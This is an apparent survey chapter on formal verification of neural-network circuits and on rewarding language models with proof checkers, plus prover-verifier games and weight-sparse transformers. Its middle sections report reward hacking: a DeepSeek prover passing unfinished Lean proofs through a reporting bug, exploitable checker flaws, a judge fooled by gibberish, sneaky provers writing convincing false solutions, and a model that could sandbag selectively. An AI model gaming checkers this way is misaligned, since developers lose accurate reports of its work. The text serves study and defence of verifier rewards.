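Researchers usually test a circuit on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample with a proof over a continuous region Z of inputs. Write f(x) for the network's output and f_C(x; a) for the output of circuit C when the other components have the values a. They define two properties, each with a tolerance t:

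Input robustness: |f_C(z; a) − f(z)| ≤ t for every input z in Z, with a fixed.

Patching robustness means that |f_C(x; a) − f(x)| ≤ t for each of a few chosen inputs x and every a that some input in Z produces.

Patching robustness resembles the strictness loss for causal models, but it covers every replacement from the region and patches all the components outside the circuit at once. To check either property, Hadad and colleagues join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use a standard verifier to bound the difference between the two outputs.

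Their search starts with the whole network and removes each component in turn if the property still holds without it. They ran it once with sampled tests and once with proofs, on small networks that classify digits, photographs and traffic signs, and on TaxiNet, a network that guides a taxiing aircraft from images of the runway. Each circuit had to work for a group of three images and small changes to them. The table gives average results for input robustness.

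| Network | Components | Circuit size, sampled | Sampled circuits that were robust | Circuit size, proven | Time with proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The sampled search took less than a second. All the circuits found with proofs were robust, because the search removes a component only when the proof succeeds. They needed only one to three more components on average than the sampled circuits, so most sampled circuits had failed because they lacked a few components.

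For the three classifiers, the proofs compare only the score of the correct class. A circuit can therefore pass even if its other nine digit scores are wrong and it would choose a different digit. The result also depends on the order in which the search considers components.

### Several faithful circuits in one network

The whole network is always a faithful circuit for itself, so Hadad and colleagues also judge circuits by size, much as Gross judges explanations by proof length. They distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a small logical network.

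Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ stands for exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Six components compute

v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

and the network combines all six with ⊕. Two equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. To remove a component, we set it to 0. A circuit is faithful here if it gives x₂ on all four possible inputs.

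| Grade of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₆ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller selection of its components is faithful | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network has fewer components | v₁ |

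Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ as their example of quasi-minimality, but it is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five changes the output. The pair v₁ and v₆ is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal, because v₆ can be removed without changing the output.

Any search that removes one component at a time can keep components the circuit doesn't need, as the circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ shows. Removing v₂ or v₃ alone makes the answer wrong, so the search keeps both, even though removing them together would leave the answer correct. For the same reason, it would keep the components kx and −kx that interchange intervention training ignored.

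Stricter grades of minimality take more computation. For a network with 72 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about seven checks, while finding a locally minimal one takes up to 2,628. To approach a cardinally minimal circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for small groups of components whose removal breaks the network, then compute the smallest set of components that includes at least one from each group. If adding components never breaks a faithful circuit, the size of this set is a lower limit on the size of the smallest faithful circuit.

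Of the 64 possible circuits in the logical network, 16 are faithful. One consists of v₁ alone and copies x₂ directly. Another consists of v₂ and v₄, which compute x₁ and x₁ ⊕ x₂, and combines them to recover x₂. Both circuits give the right answer on every input and neither contains an unnecessary part, so a proof of faithfulness cannot show which one correctly explains the network. Choosing the smaller one is a convention, and the network itself combines all six components.

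Patching also fails to distinguish the 16 circuits if all the replacement values come from one other input. They all pass because the components outside a faithful circuit always cancel one another on that input. But if each outside component can take its value from a different input, v₂ and v₃ no longer need to match, and any circuit that omits one of v₁ to v₅ will sometimes fail. The smallest circuit that passes is then v₁ to v₅, which contains every component that ever affects the sum.

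Hadad and colleagues prove a related general result. Suppose a circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of component values from the patching region is also possible there. Then a faithful circuit stays faithful when components are added, so one pass of the simple search finds a subset-minimal circuit. The logical network doesn't meet the last condition, since v₂ and v₃ are always equal, and real networks often won't meet it because their components share an input.

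Stricter patching can also produce circuits that explain very little. On CIFAR-10, the circuits with proven patching robustness kept an average of 65.6 of the network's 72 filters. Each circuit has a valid proof, but a person would still have to understand almost the whole network.

### Explanations in words

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) used interchange interventions to train a small language model to explain frozen classifiers that combine images and text. This explainer starts from the classifier's hidden values and writes a sentence. During training, a copy of the classifier's final layers receives the explainer's output and must give the same answer as the classifier, including when matching neurons in the two are swapped. The explainer learns its wording from explanations by people or GPT-4o, because the classifier's true reasons are unknown.

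This training gave the best causal consistency score in 10 of 12 combinations of classifier and dataset, although the scores ranged from 25 to 81 out of 100. In one case, the classifier answered yes when asked whether a picture showed a storm, and the explanation was "yes because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this exposes a shortcut. To confirm it, someone would have to show the classifier a coloured version and see whether the answer changed.

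The copied layers receive the explainer's numerical scores for every word in its vocabulary, added up over the length of the text, rather than the finished sentence. Those scores could encode the classifier's hidden values even if the words in the sentence have nothing to do with those values. The interventions therefore test the scores more directly than the sentence a person reads.

### Networks trained to explain themselves

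A single network can also learn to produce a prediction and its explanation together, with no part of it frozen. In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) trained networks to give a sufficient reason for each prediction, which is a set of input features, such as pixels, that keeps the prediction the same when the other features change. Finding the smallest such set for an already trained network is NP-complete, even if the other features can take only one fixed value.

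Their network has two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual prediction, and the other gives every input feature a number between 0 and 1. Features that score at least 0.5 form the reason. The network then runs again on a masked input, which keeps those features and changes the rest. Training minimises

L_pred + λ · L_faith + ξ · L_card.

The prediction loss L_pred compares the first prediction with the correct label. The faithfulness loss L_faith compares the prediction on the masked input with the first prediction, whether or not that was correct. The cardinality loss L_card is the sum of the feature scores, so it favours short reasons. The weights λ and ξ balance the three losses.

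For images, an attack program searched for the most damaging changes to the features outside the reason, with each change limited to 0.12. For text, a neutral placeholder replaced the words outside the reason. Faithfulness in the table is the share of test inputs on which the prediction stayed the same after this masking.

| Task | Average size of the reason | Faithfulness | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
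| MNIST | 1.4% of the input | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | −4.7% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 29.0% | 98.1% | −0.89% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 39.0% | 95.9% | −0.32% |

Bassan and colleagues call the image reasons "robust", but they tested them with attacks, which does not certify robustness. The network produces its reasons almost instantly, whereas on ImageNet an existing search method took more than four minutes per image on an ordinarily trained network. The search found even smaller reasons, but only 77.3% of them were faithful.

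Besides its speed advantage, joint training makes tests with masked images more meaningful. An ordinary network is not trained on such images, so its response to one may reveal little about how it treats normal images. Joint training fixes this by including masked images, but the test then does not explain the network that developers would otherwise have trained.

That new network can adapt its behaviour to its explanations. The MNIST reasons contain about 11 of the 784 pixels. The other 773 can change by at most 0.12, so the digit is still clearly visible, and such a short reason is less remarkable than it would be if those pixels were hidden. If no change of that size to any of the pixels could alter the network's prediction, the empty set would be a sufficient reason. Training can therefore shorten the reasons by making the network more robust. This is useful, but a short reason is then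 evidence of robustness, and the 11 pixels may not be the ones that matter most to the prediction.

In another MNIST experiment, Bassan and colleagues replaced the pixels outside the reason with random values. The reasons shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1% were faithful. The losses would allow a network to achieve this with a code that assigns each digit its own group of border pixels, which are black in every image. The network could recognise a 7 from the full image, then select the five pixels assigned to 7 as its reason. In the masked image, those five would stay black among random values, and the network could learn to answer 7 in response to that pattern.

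All three losses would be low, and the reasons would be short and sufficient, but we would learn nothing from them about how the network recognises a handwritten 7. The published scores do not show that this happened, but they could not rule it out. A sound verifier could not either, because the five black pixels would determine such a network's answer almost every time.

Removing the pressure for short reasons does not solve the problem. When Bassan and colleagues reduced ξ almost to zero in an experiment that set the masked pixels to black, the reasons settled at half of the image. They think this half was arbitrary and came from the random starting weights, which training had barely changed. Half the pixels are usually enough to identify a digit, so the faithfulness loss had little to correct.

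## Rewarding a model's outputs with proof checkers and verifiers

Developers can also apply formal checks to what a language model writes, such as proofs or code, and reward the model for every output that passes. The guarantee from a formal check covers only the output, not the model that wrote it.

### How a proof checker supplies a reward

Lean is a proof assistant, a language in which people write theorems and proofs for a computer to check. Its core is the kernel, a small program that tests whether each step follows from the rules of logic. Users rarely write these steps themselves and instead use tactics, commands that construct the steps. One tactic, `sorry`, closes any gap without proving anything, and Lean should then warn that the proof is unfinished.

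Dafny and Verus apply the same idea to software. A programmer writes a routine with a precondition, which describes the permitted inputs, and a postcondition, which the output must satisfy. The verifier tries to prove that every permitted input leads to an output that satisfies the postcondition.

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used Lean to train two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 671 billion. At each step of reinforcement learning, they drew 256 theorems and had the model write 32 proofs of each. A proof received a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 otherwise. As in the lie-detector experiment, they used GRPO, which compares each proof's reward with the average for all 32 proofs of the same theorem. If one proof passes, the average is 1/32, so that proof scores 31/32 above it and each of the others scores 1/32 below. If none passes, all 32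 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that theorem.

A checker's mistakes therefore matter most on theorems that the model cannot prove. If the checker accepts one false proof of such a theorem, that proof receives all the positive reinforcement. Expert iteration, another stage of the training, added the proofs that Lean accepted to the training data for the next version of the model, so it would also have added any false proof that Lean accepted.

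When the checker works, an accepted proof establishes the formal statement, however the model found it. Ren and colleagues noticed that their model's proofs often departed from the plan in its chain of thought, but Lean still accepted them. Early in training, they added a second reward for proofs that included every step of the plan, which also made the proofs more accurate on complex theorems.

### Specifications that ask for too little

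Suppose a developer asks for a sorting routine and writes only one postcondition, that the output must be in order. A routine that always returns the empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no elements out of order. The verifier correctly accepts this routine, so rewarding a model for acceptance does not favor a real sorting routine over this one. The table compares stricter postconditions on the input [3, 1, 3].

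| Postcondition | Wrong output that satisfies it |
|---|---|
| The output is in order | [ ] |
| It also has the same length as the input | [0, 0, 0] |
| It also contains the same set of values | [1, 1, 3] |
| It is in order and contains each value as often as the input does | None |

The last postcondition allows only one answer, but it doesn't limit how long the routine takes. A routine could try every ordering until it finds one that is sorted. Twenty different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, which would take up to 77 years to try at a billion per second.

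A precondition can also be impossible to satisfy. If a routine requires a list with fewer than zero elements, no input qualifies, so every postcondition holds regardless of what the code does. This is a particular risk when the model writes the specification as well as the code. Dafny and Verus also let a programmer assume a fact without proving it, much as sorry does in Lean, so a reward program has to reject outputs that use this feature.

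Theorems have the same weakness when their assumptions contradict each other. Suppose a problem correctly assumes that 16 to the power 1/4 is 2. If the person translating it into Lean forgets to mark 1/4 as a fraction, Lean may use whole-number division and round it down to 0. Since 16 to the power 0 is 1, the assumption becomes 1 = 2, from which any conclusion can be proved.

In a discussion on Lean Zulip (2025), a forum for Lean users, a participant reported that a problem in miniF2F, a standard collection of competition problems, had a wrong formal statement. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 took advantage of the error by proving the statement with exfalso, a tactic that replaces the goal with the task of finding a contradiction. Another prover, Kimina, had not solved the problem. Thomas Zhu suggested that DeepSeek's model may have learned to recognise such errors during reinforcement learning. That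 is possible, but one example can't show whether the model had learned to look for errors or just happened to find a contradiction during an ordinary proof attempt.

Developers can test a specification before they train on it. For the sorting routine, they can check that the postcondition rejects the wrong outputs in the table and accepts [1, 3, 3]. For a theorem, they can use a prover to try to derive a contradiction from the assumptions alone, or to prove the negation of the conclusion. If either attempt succeeds, the statement is faulty. If both fail, that is weaker evidence that the statement is right, because it can be consistent and provable and still differ from what the developer intended.

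### The disputed DeepSeek proofs

A more serious problem with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 involved unfinished proofs. Ren and colleagues tested their models on PutnamBench, a set of 658 problems from an undergraduate competition. The larger model solved 49. To their surprise, the smaller model solved 13 that the larger one had not when it wrote proofs without a chain of thought. They noticed that it often used two items from Lean's library, Cardinal.toNat and Cardinal.natCast_inj, which the larger model never used. They presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning.

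Lean users began checking the proofs within a day of the announcement, according to Lean Zulip's thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025). The report's appendix printed two of the smaller model's proofs, and Wang Jingting pointed out that both relied on apply?, a tactic that searches the library for a useful theorem. When apply? finds nothing that finishes the proof, it closes the gap with sorry. Pietro Monticone ran both proofs in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek had used, and confirmed that they were incomplete. He thought they contained other errors too.

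The users also checked the miniF2F proofs that DeepSeek had released. Auguste Poiroux's first automatic check found no problems, but Monticone then found that one proof used `apply?` and was incomplete. A newer version of Lean warned that this proof contained a `sorry`, while Lean 4.9.0 gave no warning. Jason Rute said that `#print axioms`, a command that lists the unproven assumptions behind a theorem, would not have exposed the gap in Lean 4.9.0 either. He called it a likely case of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean.

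Patrick Massot objected to some of Rute's wording because a soundness bug in Lean means a fault in the kernel, and this fault was in how Lean reported unfinished proofs. The distinction offers little protection in training, because the reward depended on that report. Every step from the kernel to the reward program has to be correct.

In a later thread on Lean Zulip (2025), Rute explained that the Cardinal.toNat construction changes a proof's type level in a way that triggers the bug. The mathematical skill that Ren and colleagues had described was therefore, at least in part, a way of getting unfinished proofs past the checker. Rute expected DeepSeek's miniF2F results to change by only one solution. That solution was in the validation half, so it does not affect the 88.9% that DeepSeek reported on the test half. The solutions to the 13 extra PutnamBench problems were more doubtful because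 DeepSeek had not yet released them, and Rute asked for an official check.

It also isn't clear which stage of training taught the model this trick. The suspicious pattern appeared in the mode that expert iteration had trained, but reinforcement learning followed, and nobody compared the model before and after each stage.

### How many accepted proofs were false

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, measured how often the smaller DeepSeek model produces such proofs. They kept its weights frozen and compared sampling many complete proofs with running a tree search. The search generates intermediate steps in ordinary language, writes proofs based on them, and devotes more attempts to the steps whose proofs Lean accepts.

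They added #print axioms to every proof that compiled and ran each proof again in Lean 4.15.0. A proof failed this audit if its theorem depended on sorryAx, the assumption that sorry introduces. The command worked on these proofs, presumably because Lean's developers had by then fixed the omission that Rute described. All the proofs had already passed a standard search for sorry in their text.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
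|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Sampling | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With sampling, quadrupling the number of attempts added one real solution and four false ones. These figures come from a single run on 659 problems, so the exact shares are uncertain. Still, the run independently confirms that the model produces false proofs on PutnamBench and that ordinary checks miss them.

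Vamshi and Yang audited two other provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a Kimina model, in the same way and found no false proofs. The DeepSeek model had none on miniF2F or on two sets of physics problems either. It sometimes attempted the trick there, but those attempts didn't compile. Vamshi and Yang suggest that on the physics problems the model didn't know enough physics to write the surrounding code the trick needs. Exploiting this bug therefore took some competence, and a more capable model might exploit it on more problems.

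The experiment shows that search rewarded by Lean can find more false proofs when the model can already use the trick. Because the weights were frozen, it doesn't show whether training on Lean's verdict increases the rate of false proofs. Developers who trained on these results without auditing them would reinforce false proofs in roughly two out of every five solved problems.

### Errors outside the kernel

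A different flaw came to light in September 2026. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a few lines of Lean that appear to prove the theorem. Researchers at the security company found the flaw while using the language model GPT-5.6 to review code.

The flaw involves a function that cuts a piece out of a text. Under the function's logical definition, a one-byte piece at an enormously distant position is empty, but the faster compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's native_decide tactic runs compiled code and accepts the answer. Combining the two results proves that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction which makes any statement provable. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

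The kernel was again not at fault, and this time #print axioms showed the problem by listing an extra assumption from native_decide. Lean proofs normally rest on at most three standard assumptions, and in the DeepSeek discussion the year before, Zhu had suggested accepting only proofs that use no others. A reward program with that rule would have rejected the false proof of Fermat's theorem, but also every legitimate proof that uses native_decide.

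The rule depends on #print axioms working properly, which it sometimes failed to do in 2025. A second program that checks the finished proof from scratch would add protection. Eric Wieser recommended combining such a checker with the list of assumptions, and Trail of Bits recommends alternative versions of the kernel. As with verifiers for neural networks, the second program helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes.

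No model in training is known to have used the native_decide flaw. Developers could still look for flaws of this kind before a model has any incentive to find them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) proposes an audit that identifies a dangerous verifier before training begins. Its experiments used synthetic policy checks, and the exploits included padding the output, so it is unclear how well the audit would work on a proof assistant.

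A low initial error rate may not be enough, because it does not determine how training will turn out. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses a simplified mathematical model of reinforcement learning with a fallible verifier. In every simulation, the verifier initially accepted two thirds of the responses, and the share of exploits among them was the same across simulations. Only the rejected responses differed. In one simulation, correctness soon fell while the verifier's reward kept rising, but in another both rose throughout. Training pushes a model away from rejected responses, and if these share features with the exploits, it pushes the model away from the exploits too. Developers would therefore need to repeat the audit during training.

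Much cruder exploits can fool learned verifiers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with a small language model as the judge. After about 450 training iterations, the judge's rewards diverged sharply from those of GPT-4o, a stronger model used as the reference. The trained model had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish. The Lean exploits depended on a specific bug that developers could identify and fix, but a learned judge that accepts gibberish has no such bug to correct, so the usual remedy is to train a better judge.

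### Long proofs and training for brevity

A proof can be complete and correct but useless to a human reader. Trail of Bits mentions that Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean. One DeepSeek proof fills about ten pages of the report. An excerpt that Floris van Doorn posted on the forum proves that p = 2 three times within twelve steps, and this repetition had no effect on the reward.

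Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues (2026), in *ProofOptimizer*, tried to train this habit away. They attribute it to reinforcement learning that doesn't reward provers for clarity. Their example is a proof by another system, Seed-Prover, of the first problem in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. That proof is 4,357 lines long and has 16 times as many characters as the same proof in ordinary mathematical language.

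Their system includes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites an existing proof. If the original has length x and the new proof has length y, the reward is

(x − y) / x

provided that Lean accepts the new proof and it is no longer than the original. Otherwise the reward is zero. Cutting a proof from 1,000 tokens to 700 earns 0.3, for instance, where tokens are the words and symbols of Lean code. The statement of the theorem stays fixed, so the model cannot shorten a proof by proving something easier.

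They also trained a version by expert iteration, which learned from its own successful rewrites. With one attempt per proof, the reinforcement learning model shortened miniF2F proofs by 64% on average, and the expert-iteration model by 49%. With 32 attempts, the expert-iteration model was slightly ahead, at 72% compared with 71%, because its attempts were more varied. Gu and colleagues therefore used it for their main results. They sampled many rewrites of each proof, kept the shortest valid one, and repeated the process for eight rounds. The original proofs came from Goedel-Prover-V2.

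| Proofs | Average length before | Average length after | Average reduction per proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F (194 proofs) | 334 tokens | 75 tokens | 87.9% |
| PutnamBench (75 proofs) | 1,468 tokens | 811 tokens | 57.2% |

The same method shortened four of Seed-Prover's Olympiad proofs by 44% to 54%. It also cut a proof that an integral equals 22/7 − π from 1,097 tokens to 76. Much of the original length was therefore unnecessary, and a modest model could remove it without human-written examples. However, long proofs, which most need shortening, shrank less than short ones.

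Gu and colleagues measured the length of proofs but didn't test whether readers understood the shorter ones better. Removing a fact the proof has already established three times surely helps. But some of the shorter proofs ran much more slowly, because the model had replaced an efficient argument with a brief command that checks every case by brute force. A mathematician may learn less from such a command than from the longer argument. When the researchers selected proofs that needed little computation instead of the shortest ones, the slow proofs disappeared and the rest were only slightly longer.

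Rewarding brevity also increases the incentive to exploit flaws in the checker. A real proof of a hard theorem can only be shortened so far, but a trick that closes any gap in a proof could be just a few tokens long.

### Prover-verifier games

Developers can reward a model for writing solutions that a weaker model can judge correctly, instead of using length as a stand-in for clarity. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this at OpenAI with GPT-4-family models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. The tasks were school mathematics problems with known answers, and the solutions were in ordinary language, so no formal checker was available.

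A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a smaller one, the verifier, gives each solution a score v between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct. Before each problem, the prover receives either a helpful or a sneaky role. In both roles it should convince the verifier, but its solution should be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky one. One reward that meets the method's conditions is 1 + v when the solution's correctness matches the role and 0 when it doesn't. In the helpful role, a wrong solution then earns less than a right one, however convincing it is.

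In each round of training, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then learns, by reinforcement learning, to convince the new verifier. The sneaky solutions reveal weaknesses in the verifier, and the next round corrects some of those weaknesses.

The ideal result has two properties:

- Completeness: the helpful prover's solution to every problem is correct, and the verifier accepts it.
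- Soundness: no prover of the same kind can get the verifier to accept an incorrect solution.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties are achievable. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, which real training only approximates. They could test their verifier's soundness only by attacking it, which cannot prove that the verifier is sound.

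They also gave the solutions to people who had limited time to judge them. When training rewarded only correct answers, the prover became accurate but its solutions became harder for people to judge. When training used the game instead, people judged the helpful solutions more accurately as training went on. This is encouraging because no person took part in the training, and solutions that are easier for a small verifier to check might not have been easier for people.

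Over the same rounds, people became worse at spotting the errors in sneaky solutions. The flaws had become subtler, and GPT-4 rated more of the steps as correct. The same network writes both the helpful and the sneaky solutions, so the training that makes its honest solutions easier to check also teaches it to write convincing false ones. Anyone who deployed such a model would have to keep it in the helpful role, or rely on the verifier to catch it when it left that role.

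The helpful prover solved more problems than the model had before training, but fewer than the prover trained only for correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. It shrank in later rounds but did not disappear. They define legibility only by whether a reader can check the solution, and explicitly set aside how the prover arrived at it, so even a perfectly legible solution need not describe the computation that produced it.

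### Self-proving models

Kirchner and colleagues contrast their learned verifier with the hand-written verifier that Amit and colleagues (2024) trained language models against. Those models, called self-proving models, give an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a convenient example. For 30 and 42, the model answers 6 and supplies the numbers 3 and −2 as its proof. The program checks that 6 divides both inputs and that

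3 × 30 − 2 × 42 = 6.

Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the left-hand side, and so must divide 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The program can confirm the answer with a little arithmetic, without relying on the model.

The model's ability to produce a correct answer with a valid proof is measured as an average over some distribution of inputs. For example, a model might succeed on 90% of randomly chosen pairs of numbers. The verifier's soundness, however, holds for every input and every possible model. For some harder problems, the verifier has to ask the model random questions, and a false answer then has a small chance of passing. Asking more questions can reduce that chance.

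If an ordinary model answers 90% of test questions correctly, a user can't tell whether a particular answer is right. With a self-proving model that succeeds equally often, the user can trust every answer the verifier accepts and discard the rest. The difference grows when the inputs change, for example when users start asking about much larger numbers. The ordinary model may then give more wrong answers without any warning. The self-proving model may fail to prove more of its answers, but the verifier still won't accept a wrong one.

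Lean offers the same kind of guarantee for each theorem, provided the whole checking process is sound. The verifier in a prover-verifier game offers only average rates of accepting correct solutions and rejecting false ones.

Even if a checker guarantees that every output it accepts is correct, the model can still choose which answers to prove. A model with an unwanted aim could fail to prove only the results that would work against that aim, and each rejected attempt would look like an ordinary failure on a hard problem.

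## Whether pressure to be checkable makes networks easier to understand

A proof checker that accepts a model's answer gives no account of how the model found it. Checks on the network itself might do better. According to the transparency hypothesis from the first section, training a network to pass such checks should also make it easier for people to understand. The argument has three premises:

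1. A check takes little computation only if the network's own computation has structure that the check can exploit.
2. Training under the check moves the network towards that structure.
3. People can read the structure that results.

There is fairly good evidence that training produces structure a verifier can use, but much less evidence that people can read that structure. Even if they could, relocation would still be possible, because a network can have a readable part and other parts that nobody has read.

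### Structure that a verifier can exploit

Because exact verification is slow in the worst case, a fast proof has to use something particular about the network, as Gross and colleagues' compact proofs did. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) studies explanations like Bassan and colleagues' sufficient reasons, but with a proof that the chosen pixels determine the prediction. The smallest such explanations are hard to find for networks with more than tens of non-linear units. The paper instead defines a version that allows for the limits of a given verifier, so the same network can have different explanations under different verifiers.

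A network that computes very little is also easy to check, like the earlier example that answers 7 to every image. Certified networks may therefore be simpler partly because they do the task less well, so a fair comparison has to use equally capable networks.

Training does produce the kind of structure that the check exploits. CTBENCH found fewer unstable neurons after certified training, and Xiao and colleagues' stability penalty made proofs faster. Formal explanations can also become smaller. *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024) compares an ordinary MNIST network with an adversarially trained one. On unaltered, correctly classified images, explanations averaged 177 pixels for the ordinary network and 128 for the adversarially trained one.

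These averages exclude images on which no permitted change could alter the prediction. Adversarial training raised the share of such images from 4% to 52.3%, so counting each as a zero-pixel explanation would widen the gap. However, this training used attacks rather than a provable bound. As with Bassan and colleagues' short reasons, a smaller set of pixels is mainly evidence of robustness.

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (2022) comes closer to testing the whole argument. It trains networks on a provable bound for their gradients, which measure how strongly each pixel affects the output. On two sets of medical images, the paper describes the resulting explanations as "more sparse and intuitive", though accuracy was 3% and 5% lower. Unlike sparsity, which is easy to count, intuitiveness is a matter of judgement. A map of influential pixels also doesn't show how the network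 combines them.

### Structure that a person can read

A simple network shows how far apart the two kinds of structure can be. Suppose a digit reader has no hidden layers, so that the margin between 7 and 1 is a weighted sum of the 784 pixels, with weights w₁ to w₇₈₄. If we ignore the limits of 0 and 1 on each pixel, the smallest margin within distance ε of an image x is

(margin at x) − ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|).

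A verifier can calculate this exactly in one pass, whatever the weights are. The amount subtracted depends on the sizes of the weights but not on which pixels they belong to. Weights that trace the top stroke of a 7 reduce the margin by as much as the same weights scattered at random over the image, so any pressure towards a recognisable pattern has to come from the task.

People also find formal statements hard to read. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people to validate formal specifications and found that their answers were 45% accurate, with a spread of 20 percentage points. In a follow-up study, *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) note that people had failed to validate even simple robot behaviours, although the researchers had presented the specifications in several ways. These studies concern logical formulas, not neural networks, but a network's weights are unlikely to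 be easier to read.

Prover-verifier games provide some evidence for the opposite view, since people found it easier to judge solutions written to convince a small verifier. But those solutions were ordinary text, and the training did not make the model's weights readable.

Researchers often simplify a model before trying to interpret it, but the simplification can leave out details that affect how the model behaves on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on tasks such as balancing brackets and completing code, then simplified the models' internal representations with standard tools. The simplified versions matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on tests of systematic generalisation. In some cases the original generalised and the simplified version failed,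 and in others the simplified version generalised better. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have predicted the wrong behaviour on new inputs.

### Transformers with almost all weights at zero

Two experiments directly impose readable structure on a network. Neither uses a formal checker, so they can test whether such structure helps people, but not whether training under a formal check would produce it.

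In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, they kept fewer and fewer weights, until the sparsest models had about one non-zero weight in 1,000. A neuron with so few connections cannot easily spread a concept over many other neurons. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao adds that the method rules out interference weights, which connect unrelated concepts and make a network's computation hard to follow.

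To measure the effect, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations. One task was to decide whether a string should close with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it with every other component fixed at its average value. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

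Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same overall loss. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task fell sharply.

The quotation mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to locate the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. The circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a reader could probably trace the circuit without knowing the task.

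Other circuits are more complicated. The one that counts nested brackets uses six channels with 283 connections, and the components that Gao and colleagues left out of their description add another 1,217. They think the circuit would be hard to trace without examples of the task. They interpreted three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took about a day.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar capability, both to train and to run, partly because modern chips are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gave smaller circuits and better predictions. Training on more text improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

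Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. They suggest building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in the hope that dense models use similar circuits. They also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation mark signal in a sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call these results preliminary.

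It is still difficult to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which develops sparse models as a test bed for interpretability tools, uses only five layers and a width of 256, compared with eight layers and a width of 2,048 in most of Gao and colleagues' experiments.

### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

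A small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits than a dense one, though the advantage was weaker on one of the three tasks.

Drori then used the pruning program to look for a circuit for a nonsense task, which was to continue a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The program found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed more, but the program still assembled a circuit for something training would not have taught the model.

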